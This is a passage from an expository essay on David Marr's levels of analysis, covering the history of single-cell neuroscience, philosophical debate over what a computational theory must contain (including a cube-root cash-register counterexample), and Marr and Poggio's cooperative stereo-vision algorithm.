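# Marr's levels of analysis and the claim that a theory of the task must come first

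## The problem Marr saw in the neuroscience of the 1970s

Marr's levels of analysis are a scheme for explaining systems that process information, such as brains, computer programs and cash registers. The British neuroscientist David Marr (1945–1980) explained it most fully in *Vision* (1982), a book on human sight published after his death. Marr held that to understand such a system completely, one has to know what it computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry the procedure out. He also claimed that nobody can make sense of data on nerve cells and their connections without first having an account of the task those cells perform. Both ideas grew out of his disappointment with a way of studying the brain that he had believed in during the 1960s.

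### Single cells and bug detectors

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells and sends brief electrical impulses down a fiber to others. By about 1940 physiologists had amplifiers good enough to record from one neuron at a time. The experimenter places a very fine electrode next to a cell, shows the animal various lights and objects, and records when the cell sends impulses. The cell's receptive field is the region and pattern of stimulation to which it responds. Keffer Hartline introduced the term while working on retinal ganglion cells, whose fibers make up the optic nerve. Each cell he studied responded to changes of brightness in a particular patch of the retina.

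Hartline's cells responded to a light going on, going off, or both, which seems a fairly crude signal of brightness. In 1953 the British physiologist Horace Barlow found a type of ganglion cell in the frog with a more specific response. It fired hardest when he moved a black disc, about as wide as a little finger at arm's length, rapidly back and forth. An intact frog that sees such a disc turns toward it, jumps and snaps. Barlow described these cells as "bug detectors" and concluded that much of the sensory machinery for feeding might be in the retina, where physiologists could study it.

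Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) took this further in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They recorded from single fibers of a frog's optic nerve while small objects moved around the inside of an aluminum hemisphere in front of the frog, guided by a magnet on the outside. They sorted the fibers into four kinds, which respond to standing contrast, small convex shapes, moving edges and dimming, almost regardless of the overall light level. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the convexity fibers "bug perceivers". Such a fiber responds best to a small dark object that enters its field, stops, and then moves about intermittently. It does not respond to background alone, even a moving picture of grass and flowers. This fits the way frogs feed, since a frog will starve among food that does not move.

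Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled that neither he nor Hartline had believed much of this at first. He changed his mind after finding cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to movement in one direction but hardly at all to movement in the other. By 1969 he was calling sensory neurons "quite sophisticated pattern recognizers".

Meanwhile David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of anesthetized cats. Spots of light work well on retinal cells, but these cortical cells responded best to a slit of light at a particular angle. Simple cells, as they named them, responded to a slit in a definite place, while complex cells tolerated some variation in its position. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell adds up inputs whose round receptive fields lie in a row, and that a complex cell adds up inputs from simple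 cells of the same orientation. Wurtz (2009), in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, remembers finding this "riveting" as a psychology graduate student. Psychologists had a century of observations about perception but almost no idea what cortical neurons did with an image. Hubel and Wiesel's work gave them the bottom of a hierarchy that they could imagine following upward. In 1972 Charles Gross and his collaborators reported cells much further along the visual pathway that seemed to respond to hands.

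Barlow stated this outlook as doctrine that same year, in five propositions he called dogmas. According to the first, as Marr quotes it, an account of what a single nerve cell passes on to other cells, and of how it responds to them, is "a complete enough description for functional understanding of the nervous system". On this view, nothing else in the brain observes this activity, so there is nothing further to describe. The abstract of Barlow's paper, reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, is milder. There Barlow calls for the study of interactions between cells, because behavior depends on how those interactions are organized. This is closer to a doctrine about circuits than about single cells, but Barlow still doesn't ask separately for an account of what the circuits are for. In his second dogma, he does go some way toward such an account by proposing that sensory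 systems represent the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.

### Description without explanation

Marr wrote that he had once thought truth "was basically neural", and at Cambridge he produced detailed theories of several brain structures, including one of the cerebellum in 1969. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of *Vision*, he describes how the excitement wore off in the 1970s, which brought no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s. Hubel and Wiesel had turned to anatomy, and Barlow to psychophysics, the measurement of what people perceive under controlled stimulation. Most other physiologists were studying development, or the known cell types in more detail. In Marr's judgment, none of this had revealed what the visual cortex does.

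Marr's history is partisan. Wurtz traces an explosion of later studies, in awake monkeys and in other cortical areas, to Hubel and Wiesel's experiments. Still, Wurtz's own first recordings from awake monkeys, published in 1969, lend Marr some support. He had expected results from awake animals to differ, but he found the familiar oriented receptive fields and little that was new. Shimon Ullman, Marr's student and later his colleague, wrote in the foreword to the 2010 reissue of *Vision* that a full understanding of the first two visual areas of the cortex was almost as elusive as it had been thirty years earlier.

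Marr thought that physiology and psychophysics described the behavior of cells and of people without explaining it. If someone found the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only when one's grandmother comes into view, we would know that it exists, but not why the brain has it or how to construct it from the outputs of cells that physiologists had already found. Marr held that anyone who could answer those questions could write a program that did the same thing. By this test, Gross's discovery of hand detectors fell short, because it had not enabled anyone to program one. So did Marr's own theory of the cerebellum, which, even if correct, gave little help to someone trying to program a mechanical arm.

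The word "detector" made the gap easy to miss. Many ganglion cells have a receptive field in which light at the center and light in the surrounding ring have opposite effects. People called such a cell a blob detector because it responds to a blob. But it also responds to a line, an edge or a pair of blobs, so its firing does not establish that a blob is there. In the imaginary dialogue near the end of *Vision*, Marr complains that people also thought of Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells as both filters and feature detectors, and calls this "criminal, intellectually". Finding an edge from the output of such filters takes further work, which somebody has to specify. The frog's retina does not strictly detect flies either. It responds to dark, moving spots of about the right size, which are usually flies where frogs live.

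### Trying to program vision

In 1973 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert invited Marr to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He went because he thought the best way to find out what is difficult about a task is to attempt it. Vision turned out to be very difficult. Almost nobody had suspected this in the 1960s, because people see without effort.

Finding edges in images proved harder than researchers had expected. The obvious program searches an image for sharp changes in brightness. But in a real photograph, any textured surface produces many broken edge fragments, uneven lighting causes further problems, and a genuine edge tends to fade in and out along its length. Some edges that are important to three-dimensional shape produce no change in brightness at all. Some researchers kept inventing new edge-finding operations and trying them on pictures,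 but they could not prove that any was best because nobody had stated exactly what such an operation was supposed to achieve. Others limited themselves to scenes of matte white blocks on a black background. For these scenes, David Waltz cataloged the ways edges and shadows can physically meet, and his program could often find a unique interpretation of a line drawing. Contrary to researchers' hopes, such solutions did not carry over to ordinary scenes.

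Marr found a better model in Edwin Land and John McCann's work on color. They wanted to separate the brightness changes in an image caused by surface reflectance from those caused by illumination. They suggested that illumination usually varies gradually across a scene, whereas reflectance often changes abruptly at a boundary, so filtering out the gradual changes should leave the ones due to the surfaces. Marr came to think this was wrong as an account of human color vision, but he kept the form of the argument. Land and McCann had stated the problem without reference to neurons or programs, and a general fact about the physical world made it solvable.

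Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who was then in Tübingen, developed the idea into a general scheme, with four levels in a 1976 memo and three in *Vision*. Among their predecessors, Marr mentions Leon Harmon. According to a 1984 essay on the book in The New York Review of Books, the philosophers Hilary Putnam, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor had insisted on the same distinctions, and Marr applied them with a rigor that gave new insight into vision.

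Marr had leukemia, but in his preface he wrote only that "certain events" in December 1977 had forced him to write the book several years early. He dated the preface summer 1979 and died in Boston on November 17, 1980 (Poggio, 1981, *Marr's Approach to Vision*).

### The three levels

Marr introduces the scheme with the example of airline reservation computers. Someone who knew everything about how the computers work would still not understand the reservation system without knowing something about aircraft, time zones, fares and exchange rates. Understanding a machine that performs a particular task therefore requires understanding both the computer and the computation it carries out. His standard example of such a machine is a supermarket cash register.

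| Level | Questions it answers | The cash register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computational | What does the system compute, why is that the right thing to compute, and what is the logic of the strategy? | It adds. The reason it adds, and does not multiply, lies in what people expect of a bill. |
| Algorithmic | How does the system represent its input and output, and by what steps does it get from one to the other? | Decimal digits; add the rightmost column first and carry. |
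| Implementational | How do physical parts realize the representation and the steps? | Gears in an old machine, transistors in a newer one. |

"Computational" is a misleading word here. A computational theory in Marr's sense may consist entirely of mathematics and facts about the world, and has nothing to do with simulating anything on a computer.

For Marr, a representation is a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. Numerals are the simplest case. The Arabic numeral 37 makes explicit that the number is three tens and seven ones. The binary numeral for the same number, 100101, makes explicit that it is 32 + 4 + 1, a sum of powers of two. In Roman notation it is XXXVII. Each notation makes different facts about the number easy to see. A power of ten is easy to recognize in Arabic numerals and a power of two in binary. The choice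 of notation also limits which procedures are convenient. Column-by-column addition with carrying works in Arabic or binary notation, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals.

One computation allows many representations, and each representation usually allows several algorithms. One algorithm can also run on several kinds of hardware. Philosophers call this freedom in choosing algorithms and hardware multiple realizability. In one of Marr's examples, a child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying a digit where necessary, may be following the same algorithm as a cash register, with neurons in place of wires and transistors. His more extravagant example is tic-tac-toe, which has a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose. Many people have programmed it on ordinary computers, and W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a working version out of Tinkertoys, a children's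 wooden construction set.

Marr acknowledges limits on the freedom to pair any algorithm with any hardware. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, while the computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates. Biological wires are easy to add because they grow individually and in three dimensions. A highly parallel algorithm therefore suits a brain better than it suited those computers.

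### Which level explains what

If the levels are this loosely connected, some phenomena may need explaining at only one or two of them. Marr explained the afterimage people see after staring at a light bulb mainly by the physical mechanism of the eye. He also gave a mainly physical explanation for why a suitable mixture of three primary colors can match any color: we have three types of cone, the receptor cells for color.

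The Necker cube is a plain line drawing of a transparent cube that appears to flip between two orientations in depth as one looks at it. Part of the explanation must be that the brain contains a network with two stable states. But Marr thought few people would be satisfied with an account that didn't also explain that the flat drawing has two equally plausible interpretations as a solid object, and that the visual system's task is to recover solid objects from flat images.

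Marr used the same division into levels to reject a popular objection, that brains cannot be like computers because brains work in parallel and computers serially. He replied that this is a difference between algorithms. One can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one, so the difference is no reason to think a computer could not do the same tasks as a brain.

Marr made two separate claims. The first is that the levels are separable. He described them as "coupled, but only loosely", and when the objector in his dialogue asks whether they are really independent, Marr answers "Not really", but maintains that the task alone determines the computational theory. The second is that a theory of the task must come before anyone can understand circuit data, meaning facts about a system's parts, their connections and their activity. Marr called the computational level "critically important", and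 compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying flight through feathers alone. Poggio, writing within a year of Marr's death, said more modestly that Marr had stressed this level because others had neglected it, not because it matters most. One can agree with Poggio that a complete explanation covers all three levels and still doubt that research has to start with the computational level, since Barlow had formed a fair idea of what one class of frog cell was for by recording from it and watching frogs eat.

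## What a computational theory has to contain

Marr's fullest simple example of a computational theory is his account of the cash register. His argument for the "why", the reason the machine should add, has a gap. Philosophers have also disagreed about whether the "why" belongs to the computational level and what would count as supplying it.

### The theory of the cash register

Marr describes what a cash register does as a mapping, a rule that assigns a single number to each pair of numbers. Addition maps the pair (3, 4) to 7. The order of the numbers makes no difference, since 3 + 4 = 4 + 3, and neither does the grouping, since (3 + 4) + 5 = 3 + (4 + 5). Adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged. Every number has an inverse, and the two add to zero, as 4 and −4 do. These properties hold whatever notation and procedure the register uses.

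None of it explains why a shop wants a machine that adds and not one that multiplies. For that, Marr turns in *The Philosophy and the Approach* to rules that people intuitively accept about paying for things:

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as buying just the something.
2. The order in which goods reach the cashier does not affect the total.
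3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately does not affect the total.
4. A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent nothing.

These are constraints, facts about the task that narrow down which computation is right. They correspond to the properties of addition involving zero, order, grouping and inverses. Marr writes that it is "a mathematical theorem" that these conditions define addition, which is therefore the appropriate thing to compute.

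### A register that obeys the rules and gets the bill wrong

There is no such theorem. The four properties are the axioms of what mathematicians call a commutative group, and many operations besides addition satisfy them. Consider a register that cubes each price, adds the cubes and takes the cube root:

a ⊕ b = ∛(a³ + b³)

For items priced 3 and 4, this gives ∛(27 + 64) = ∛91, so the customer pays about 4.50. Yet the register satisfies all four rules. Buying nothing adds nothing to the bill, because ∛(a³ + 0³) = a. Order makes no difference, because a³ + b³ = b³ + a³. Three items come to ∛(a³ + b³ + c³) however the cashier groups them. If the cashier enters a refund as a negative price, it cancels the purchase, because (−a)³ = −a³.

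Even if the register handles only whole pennies, the axioms allow operations other than addition. For example, the register could write each price in binary and add the columns without carrying. This satisfies the axioms, with each price as its own inverse, so the cashier refunds an item by entering it a second time. Items at 3 and 4 pennies, or 011 and 100 in binary, come to 111, which is 7, the correct bill. But two items at 3 pennies each come to 000, so the register charges 0 instead of 6.

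Reading "total" in Marr's third rule as all the money the customer hands over would save his claim, but only by assuming that separate payments add up. A customer who pays 3 for one pile and 4 for the other hands over 7, while the cube-root register charges only 4.50 for the two piles together, so on this reading the register breaks the rule. But the argument then starts from addition instead of arriving at it. Marr labels the rule "associativity", which is the weaker condition that the cube-root register meets.

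The missing rule is that raising an item's price by a penny raises the bill by a penny. If prices are in whole pennies and the only item costs *a*, the bill is *a* by the first rule. As the price of a second item rises from zero a penny at a time, the bill goes to *a* + 1, then *a* + 2, and reaches *a* + *b* when the second item costs *b*. So the rule for zero and the penny rule leave addition as the only possibility, and the rules about order, grouping and refunds follow from it. Vaguer rules, such as requiring the bill to rise whenever a price does or to be the same in dollars as in cents, would not have been enough, because the cube-root register already satisfies them.

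Marr's four rules explain why a cash register doesn't multiply prices, because if it did, a free item would reduce the whole bill to zero. But they don't explain why it adds prices instead of taking the cube root of the sum of their cubes, which also satisfies the rules. Constraints can explain why one computation was chosen over another only if they rule the other out.

Marr considered it an important feature of the theory that its constraints define the operation uniquely. He described the search for constraints that are both powerful enough and generally true of the world as a central theme of his work on vision. These two requirements are hard to satisfy together because a stronger constraint is easier to violate. For example, the penny rule fails in any shop where the cheapest of three items is free, so a register in that shop should not simply add the prices.

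### Grammar as a computational theory

Marr called Noam Chomsky's 1965 theory of grammar "a true computational theory", although it has no counterpart to the shopping rules. It specifies how an English sentence breaks down into its grammatical parts, but not how a listener finds them. Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, which also reflects accidents such as stopping mid-sentence. His theory used "transformations", which look like steps in a program. Terry Winograd, who wrote programs that handled English, objected that nobody could run the theory in reverse on a computer to analyze sentences. Marr replied that finding an algorithm for a grammar is a different job from formulating the grammar.

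Marr also wrote that Chomsky's theory is concerned solely with "what", which makes it only half of a computational theory by the standard Marr had set with the cash register a few pages earlier. He suggested that later work by Chomsky and Howard Lasnik might supply some of the "why" by showing that certain odd restrictions in the grammar result from the limited computing power available for analyzing sentences. This would explain the grammar by a limit within the speaker, whereas Marr's reasons for addition came from outside the register.

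*The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis* (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015) lists several philosophers who have taken the comparison with Chomsky as the general pattern. According to these philosophers, the computational level describes an idealized competence and the two lower levels describe actual performance. This reading fits a pocket calculator, which we say adds even though its display can show only so many digits. But it gives Marr's four shopping rules no clear role, because one can describe an ideal adder without mentioning shops.

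### The mathematical function and its surroundings

In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, the philosopher Frances Egan defends the value of describing a system by the mathematical function it computes. One of her examples is the control of eye position. People can hold their eyes still at an arbitrary angle for twenty seconds or more in complete darkness, so the brain presumably keeps a record of where the eyes are pointing. The brainstem network thought to keep this record receives brief signals for eye velocity and produces lasting signals for eye position. It computes the mathematical function of integration by accumulating its inputs, adding or subtracting according to the direction of movement.

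Egan argues that mathematicians understood integration independently of brains. Someone who recognizes that the network integrates can see a pattern in inputs and outputs that might otherwise seem a jumble, and can predict its response to untried inputs. The function also defines what counts as a mistake. A hand may overshoot a cup because the motor system has miscalculated the difference between two positions, but a purely physical description of the neurons does not include the idea of miscalculation.

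Some philosophers of neuroscience, including David Kaplan and Carl Craver, reply that a model explains a capacity only as far as its variables correspond to parts and activities of the mechanism responsible. Egan answers that, in a leading model of the eye-position network, only the state of the whole network stores the position, not any cell or group of cells within it. Since the whole network is not one of its own parts, integration would explain nothing here by that criterion.

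Another objection is that a function merely summarizes behavior, as Kepler's laws summarize the motions of the planets even though the planets compute nothing. Egan replies that the brain, unlike a planet, has a cognitive capacity to explain, and that the model is a hypothesis about how the brain succeeds at its task.

That reply brings in the environment, because what counts as success depends on it. Egan accepts this and discusses Shimon Ullman's proposal that the visual system recovers the shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it, by finding the one rigid arrangement that fits all three views. She points out that this works only because most objects keep their shape as they move. On her account, a system has a cognitive capacity by computing a mathematical function in its normal environment. She therefore includes general facts about the environment in Marr's top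 level, although critics often present her as reducing that level to mathematics. She claims only that these facts do not help determine which function the system computes.

Tyler Burge and Patricia Kitcher read Marr's theory as identifying perceptual states partly by the perceiver's surroundings, a view that Egan disputed in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*. On Burge's view, two physically identical people could be in different perceptual states if they lived in different worlds. Egan (2014), in *Reply to Matthen*, allows that the same mechanism might represent different things in another environment, but maintains that its mathematical function, algorithm and neural implementation would be the same. *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* argues that Burge is in some sense right about Marr's theory, but that researchers can still explain behavior without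 considering what perceptual states refer to.

Oron Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, uses an electronic gate to argue that the function itself can depend on what lies outside. The gate has two inputs, and its output voltage is high if at least one input is high:

| First input | Second input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| low | low | low |
| low | high | high |
| high | low | high |
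| high | high | high |

If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR. If a low voltage stands for "true", it computes AND, because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Suppose an engineer connects the gate to two pressure sensors and a robot arm so that pressure on either sensor moves the arm. We would explain this by saying that the gate computes OR. If the engineer connects the same gate, physically unchanged, using the opposite voltage convention, the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sensors, and we would say that the gate computes AND.

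Shagrir holds that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes. He acknowledges rival answers, including one that appeals only to the gate's causal connections with nearby inputs and outputs. The example convincingly shows that the gate's surroundings matter, but it doesn't require representation. An engineer who knew how the sensors and the arm responded to high and low voltages could choose between OR and AND without considering what any voltage represented.

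### Relations inside and relations outside

Shagrir (2010), in *Marr on computational-level theories*, gives the "why" a definite form. It has to explain why the function is appropriate for the task, and it does so by showing that the relations between the representing cells resemble the mathematical relations between the things those cells represent. Bechtel and Shagrir apply this to the same eye-position network that Egan discusses. If an eye turns with velocity *v*, then after a time *T*

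new position = old position + ∫₀ᵀ v(t) dt

An eye that turns at 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second ends up 10 degrees from where it began, whatever the brain does. Its change in position is its velocity integrated over time. The network performs the same operation on neural signals, so its output is right for holding the eyes in their new position. If it performed a different operation, such as factorizing numbers, it would send the eyes to the wrong place. Bechtel and Shagrir accept that the match between brain and world is never exact.

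The match also helped researchers discover the function. Electrical recordings had shown that the system turns velocity signals into position signals. Because theorists already knew how position depends on velocity, they quickly inferred that the network integrates.

Shagrir's account explains only part of what Marr wanted to explain about the cash register. A register that adds gets the bill right because customers owe the sum of the prices, so the operation in the machine matches a relation in the shop. But this doesn't explain why customers owe the sum, and Marr's four rules were meant to explain that.

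In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel argue that the computational level also serves to pick out the phenomenon that a mechanism has to explain. Most of the things one can measure precisely about an organism do not call for a mechanism of their own. Physiologists spent about a century trying to explain how animals produce heat. The effort ended quickly around 1930, when they recognized heat as a waste product that an animal cannot use to do work. The productive question was how cells make ATP, the molecule in which they store usable energy. Measurements of heat could not by themselves have shown that this was the question to ask, because that depends on what the animal needs.

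Shagrir and Bechtel also stress mathematical precision. Many mechanisms behave in roughly the same way but differ in the numbers, so a loose description of the phenomenon leaves too many candidates. For this reason they reject the common view that the computational level just names a task, such as detecting edges. Physiologists already knew that some cells respond to oriented lines before Marr proposed any computational theory of them. Shagrir and Bechtel also reject Craver and Gualtiero Piccinini's view that the level is an incomplete sketch of the mechanism, because it relates a system's function to the world outside, which a sketch of the system's inside does not do.

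### Tasks, solutions and constraints

Aliya Rumana, in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, objects that this approach treats a task and its solution as the same thing. In edge detection, the task is to mark the places in an image that correspond to physical edges. Marr's mathematical function, which this report discusses along with the retina, is one solution. It misses rounded edges, where brightness changes smoothly, and responds to glare where there is no edge. Modern machine vision tends to use other methods, such as one that John Canny published in 1986. If the task were identical to Marr's function, Canny's method would not solve it.

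Rumana also points out that Marr preferred his function partly because it is efficient to compute. Efficiency matters only to a system with limited resources, and different limits favor different solutions. Rumana therefore proposes that a mechanism suits a task when it satisfies the constraints on performing that task better than chance, whether or not it matches anything in the world.

Rumana's main example is the barn owl, which can turn toward a sound in total darkness and usually faces within a degree or two of the source. A sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first. The source's angle in degrees is 0.38 times the delay between the ears in microseconds, minus 0.54, so a delay of 80 microseconds puts the source about 30 degrees to the side. Two microphones with an insulating block between them, wired to a motor, could in principle also turn toward a sound. By Rumana's count, that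 device has two working parts, while the owl's system has ten.

Rumana suggests that the owl needs so many because its brain has to handle the sound alongside many other demands. To keep these from interfering, the brain compresses the information into a small cluster of neurons and later spreads it out again to turn the head. It can do this only gradually. Rumana describes this explanation as speculative.

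If it is correct, it explains why the mechanism is built the way it is, which the task alone does not explain. But it is not a counterexample to Shagrir's view on the choice of function, because Rumana grants that the owl's task has a mathematical description, and the equation relating delay to angle is the kind of external relation Shagrir has in mind. The distinction between task and solution is the stronger objection. Shagrir and Bechtel partly anticipate it when they allow that a rough rule of thumb can suit a task if it captures real relations in the world.

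Marr's argument about the cash register starts from constraints, as Rumana recommends. But the cube-root register shows that several operations may satisfy the same constraints, in which case the constraints cannot explain why a system computes one operation rather than another.

When several solutions are possible, an engineer might choose the best one, but evolution may not have produced it. In *Marr's Computational Theory of Vision*, Kitcher (1988) asked what vision would have to be like for Marr's project to succeed. She objected that the project depends on assuming an optimal solution, when natural selection often leaves organisms with something less.

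A related danger is fitting the task to the system. Carlos Zednik's *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science* describes how researchers who calculate the optimal behavior for a task often find that people behave differently, and then adjust their description of the environment until the optimal behavior matches what people do. Some of them regard this as an efficient way to discover the "what" and the "why" together, while critics call it fitting a model after the fact. The critics have a point when only the behavior supports the adjustment, because a "why" that researchers can adjust to fit any behavior doesn't rule out any alternatives.

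### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

Suppose a technician has a list of the bills that a cash register produces for every pair of prices, but knows nothing else about the machine. Those who equate the computational level with competence would want the technician to replace the list with a general rule that ignores the machine's occasional errors. They would consider that rule a complete computational theory. Egan would also want more than a list. She would count recognizing that the machine adds as a real advance in understanding, but she would say that explaining how it produces correct bills requires facts about the shop.

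For Shagrir, saying that the machine adds gives only the "what". If the list recorded voltages instead of prices, it might not establish even that the machine adds, as the gate shows. Shagrir and Bechtel would add that the technician needs to know about the shop to see why the output that matters is the bill rather than the machine's hum or heat. Rumana's account requires a standard for which outputs are correct. Zednik notes that some capacities depend on continuous feedback from the environment, which makes it hard to divide the behavior into inputs and outputs.

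Marr's definition supports the view that a computational theory needs more than a mapping from inputs to outputs, since he required separate arguments about what the system computes and why, though he was more lenient with Chomsky. A faulty cash register gives a good reason to agree with him. Suppose it charges 4.50 for items priced 3 and 4, and combines every other pair of prices the same way. Then "it takes the cube root of the sum of the cubes" accurately describes its inputs and outputs. To say that the register is broken, one has to know what shoppers expect of a bill. That knowledge has to include something like the penny rule, because the register obeys all four of the rules that Marr listed.

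## Stereo vision: one computation, two algorithms

Marr's most fully developed example of the three levels is stereo vision, the ability to judge depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, called it the first problem that anyone had followed from the structure of the computation to predictions about perception and neurons. Poggio, who did the work with him, wrote five years later that nobody had yet analyzed any part of vision at every level. By then he and Marr had replaced the algorithm in Marr's example but kept the computational theory.

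### The matching problem

A nearby finger seems to jump against the background when a viewer looks at it with one eye and then the other. The difference between an object's positions in the two eyes' images is its disparity. Disparity depends on distance, so once the brain has measured disparity, it needs only trigonometry to recover depth.

The hard part is finding out which point in one image matches which point in the other. If someone shone a single spot of light on a surface, each eye would see one spot, and there would be only one possible match. Suppose instead that each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot in the left image could pair with any dot in the right, which makes 16 possible matches. Only four are correct, and the other twelve are "false targets", each of which puts a dot at a depth where there isn't one.

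In 1960 Béla Julesz showed that the brain can solve this problem without first recognizing objects in each image and then matching, say, a nose to a nose. He invented the random-dot stereogram, which Marr describes in *The Philosophy and the Approach*. A computer fills a grid with black and white squares at random to make the left eye's image. For the right eye, it copies the grid, shifts a square block in the middle slightly to the left, and fills the resulting gap with new random squares. Each image on its own looks like noise, but a person who views one with each eye sees a square floating in front of a background.

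Since the images contain no recognizable objects, shading or perspective, disparity alone must produce the depth. Marr concluded that stereo vision is a separate module, which a theorist can study without first explaining the rest of sight. He also gave Julesz's demonstration most of the credit for making the computational problem well defined. So an experiment on human perception preceded the theory of the task. That doesn't contradict the priority claim, which concerns circuit data, but it means the theory didn't come from reflection alone.

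### Two facts about matter

Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, looked for facts about the physical world that would separate correct matches from false ones. They settled on two:

- A given point on a surface is in only one place at a time. This yields the rule of uniqueness: each item in each image gets at most one disparity.
- Matter is cohesive. It forms separate objects, whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. This yields the rule of continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere, with jumps only at the edges of objects.

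These rules hold only if the items being matched correspond to real things on a surface. Marr and Poggio's example is a goldfish in a bowl. The brightness at one point in the image may come partly from the fish and partly from the glass, so it has no single depth. A sharp change in brightness usually comes from just one source, such as the fish, the bowl or a reflection, so it can be assigned a depth. They therefore proposed matching descriptions of these changes rather than raw brightness values. In *Vision*, Marr added a third rule, compatibility, which allows two items to match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. In a random-dot stereogram, black dots can therefore match only black dots.

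Marr then went further and claimed that, in a scene with enough detail, any set of matches that obeys all three rules is the physically correct one. He sketched a proof for random dots. Suppose dots occupy 10% of the positions in each image. When the right image is slid over the left by the correct disparity, every dot lands on its partner, so dots match at 10% of positions. At any other disparity, dots coincide only by chance, at 10% of 10%, or 1%, of positions. A patch of 1,000 positions therefore has about 100 matches at the correct disparity and about 10 at each wrong one. Continuity ensures that some patches are large enough for this difference to show, and uniqueness requires choosing one disparity for each patch.

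This argument is better than the one about the cash register, whose rules did not single out addition, but it depends on the dots being random. On wallpaper with a repeating pattern, shifting one image by a full repeat produces as many matches as the correct disparity does, except at the edges, so a wrong depth can satisfy all three rules.

### The cooperative algorithm

Marr and Poggio's 1976 algorithm runs on a three-dimensional grid of simple processors, which they called cells. Each cell corresponds to one possible match, at position (*x*, *y*) with disparity *d*, and its state is 1 or 0. At the start, every cell where a dot in the left image could match a dot in the right has state 1, false targets included. All the cells then update repeatedly by the same rule:

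new state = σ(supporters − ε × rivals + initial state)

The supporters are active cells nearby with the same disparity. Adding them builds in continuity. The rivals are active cells along the line of sight from either eye, which would give the same dot a second partner. Subtracting them builds in uniqueness. The number ε sets how heavily each rival counts. The threshold function σ gives 1 if the total is high enough and 0 otherwise. In their demonstrations, Marr and Poggio used an ε of 2 and a threshold of 3.

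With made-up counts of supporters and rivals, one round of updating looks like this:

| Cell | Supporters | Rivals | Initial state | Total | New state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct match | 10 | 3 | 1 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 1 |
| False target | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 − 6 + 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Gap between dots | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6 − 2 + 0 = 4 | 1 |

The correct match and the false target start in the same state and have the same number of rivals, but the correct match survives because it has more neighbors at its own disparity. If the false target was one of its rivals, the correct match's total rises to 7 in the next round, other things being equal. The cell in the gap switches on even though there is no dot there, so the network fills in a continuous surface between scattered dots.

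Marr and Poggio called the algorithm "cooperative" because purely local interactions produce order across the whole grid. In their main example, black squares cover half of each image and the hidden shape is a stack of square steps. The initial state mixes true and false matches, and by the 14th iteration the steps are clear and stable. With a fixed threshold, the algorithm solved stereograms with densities from 50% down to less than 10%, though it took longer on sparse ones. With a threshold that adjusted to the number of active cells, it also solved one with a density of 5%, and Marr reported success below that in a paper from the same year. The network also failed in a way that resembles human perception. When the two images agree at the border of a square but become unrelated toward its center, the network never settles on a solution for the center, which people see as shimmering.

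It was hard to prove that the network would settle. Marr and Poggio could show this for random-dot stereograms over a wide range of settings, but according to *David Marr* (1991), an appraisal of his work, people who attempted a general analysis found the equations as intractable as Conway's game of "life". In that game, simple rules for switching squares on and off produce very complicated patterns. In 1982, John Hopfield provided a more general approach by defining an "energy" for networks with symmetric connections, such as this one, that never increases when cells update one at a time.

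### Networks that computed something else

Several researchers had already proposed networks of this kind. Marr complained in *Vision* that "not one of them computed the right thing", because their designers had not first worked out what a stereo network should compute.

His clearest example is a 1975 network by Parvati Dev. As in Marr and Poggio's network, neighboring cells of the same disparity support each other, but cells inhibit each other along a line running straight out from a point between the eyes instead of along the line of sight from each eye. This assumes that any direction from the viewer meets only one surface, but someone looking into a shallow lake sees two surfaces in the same direction, the water and the bottom. The physical constraint is that a single marking cannot lie on both. Another network, by Hirai and Fukushima, had the right inhibition but replaced continuity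 with a preference for small disparities.

This is good evidence for the value of a computational theory. Dev's network and Marr and Poggio's have much the same parts, and the reason for preferring one pattern of inhibition has to do with lakes and markings, not cells. Marr wrote in 1976 that the computational problem, not any property of neurons, determines which cells should excite or inhibit which. But the evidence doesn't show how much the mistake matters in practice. Marr and Poggio wrote only that the earlier geometry "apparently" fails to give a satisfactory algorithm, and they allowed that a brain might deviate slightly from their own. *David Marr* credits Dev and J. I. Nelson with anticipating the network's simple design, and Marr and Poggio with interpreting the constraints and giving a convincing demonstration.

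### Why Marr and Poggio changed the algorithm

Marr and Poggio got the computational theory right, but it did not lead them to the algorithm that people use. In 1976 they presented the network as a solution to the problem and left open whether the brain works that way. They wrote that the answer depended on whether the brain has many types of cell, each sharply tuned to its own disparity, or just three broad pools for near, far and roughly zero. In *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (1979), they decided that the evidence pointed away from the network's cooperative algorithm.

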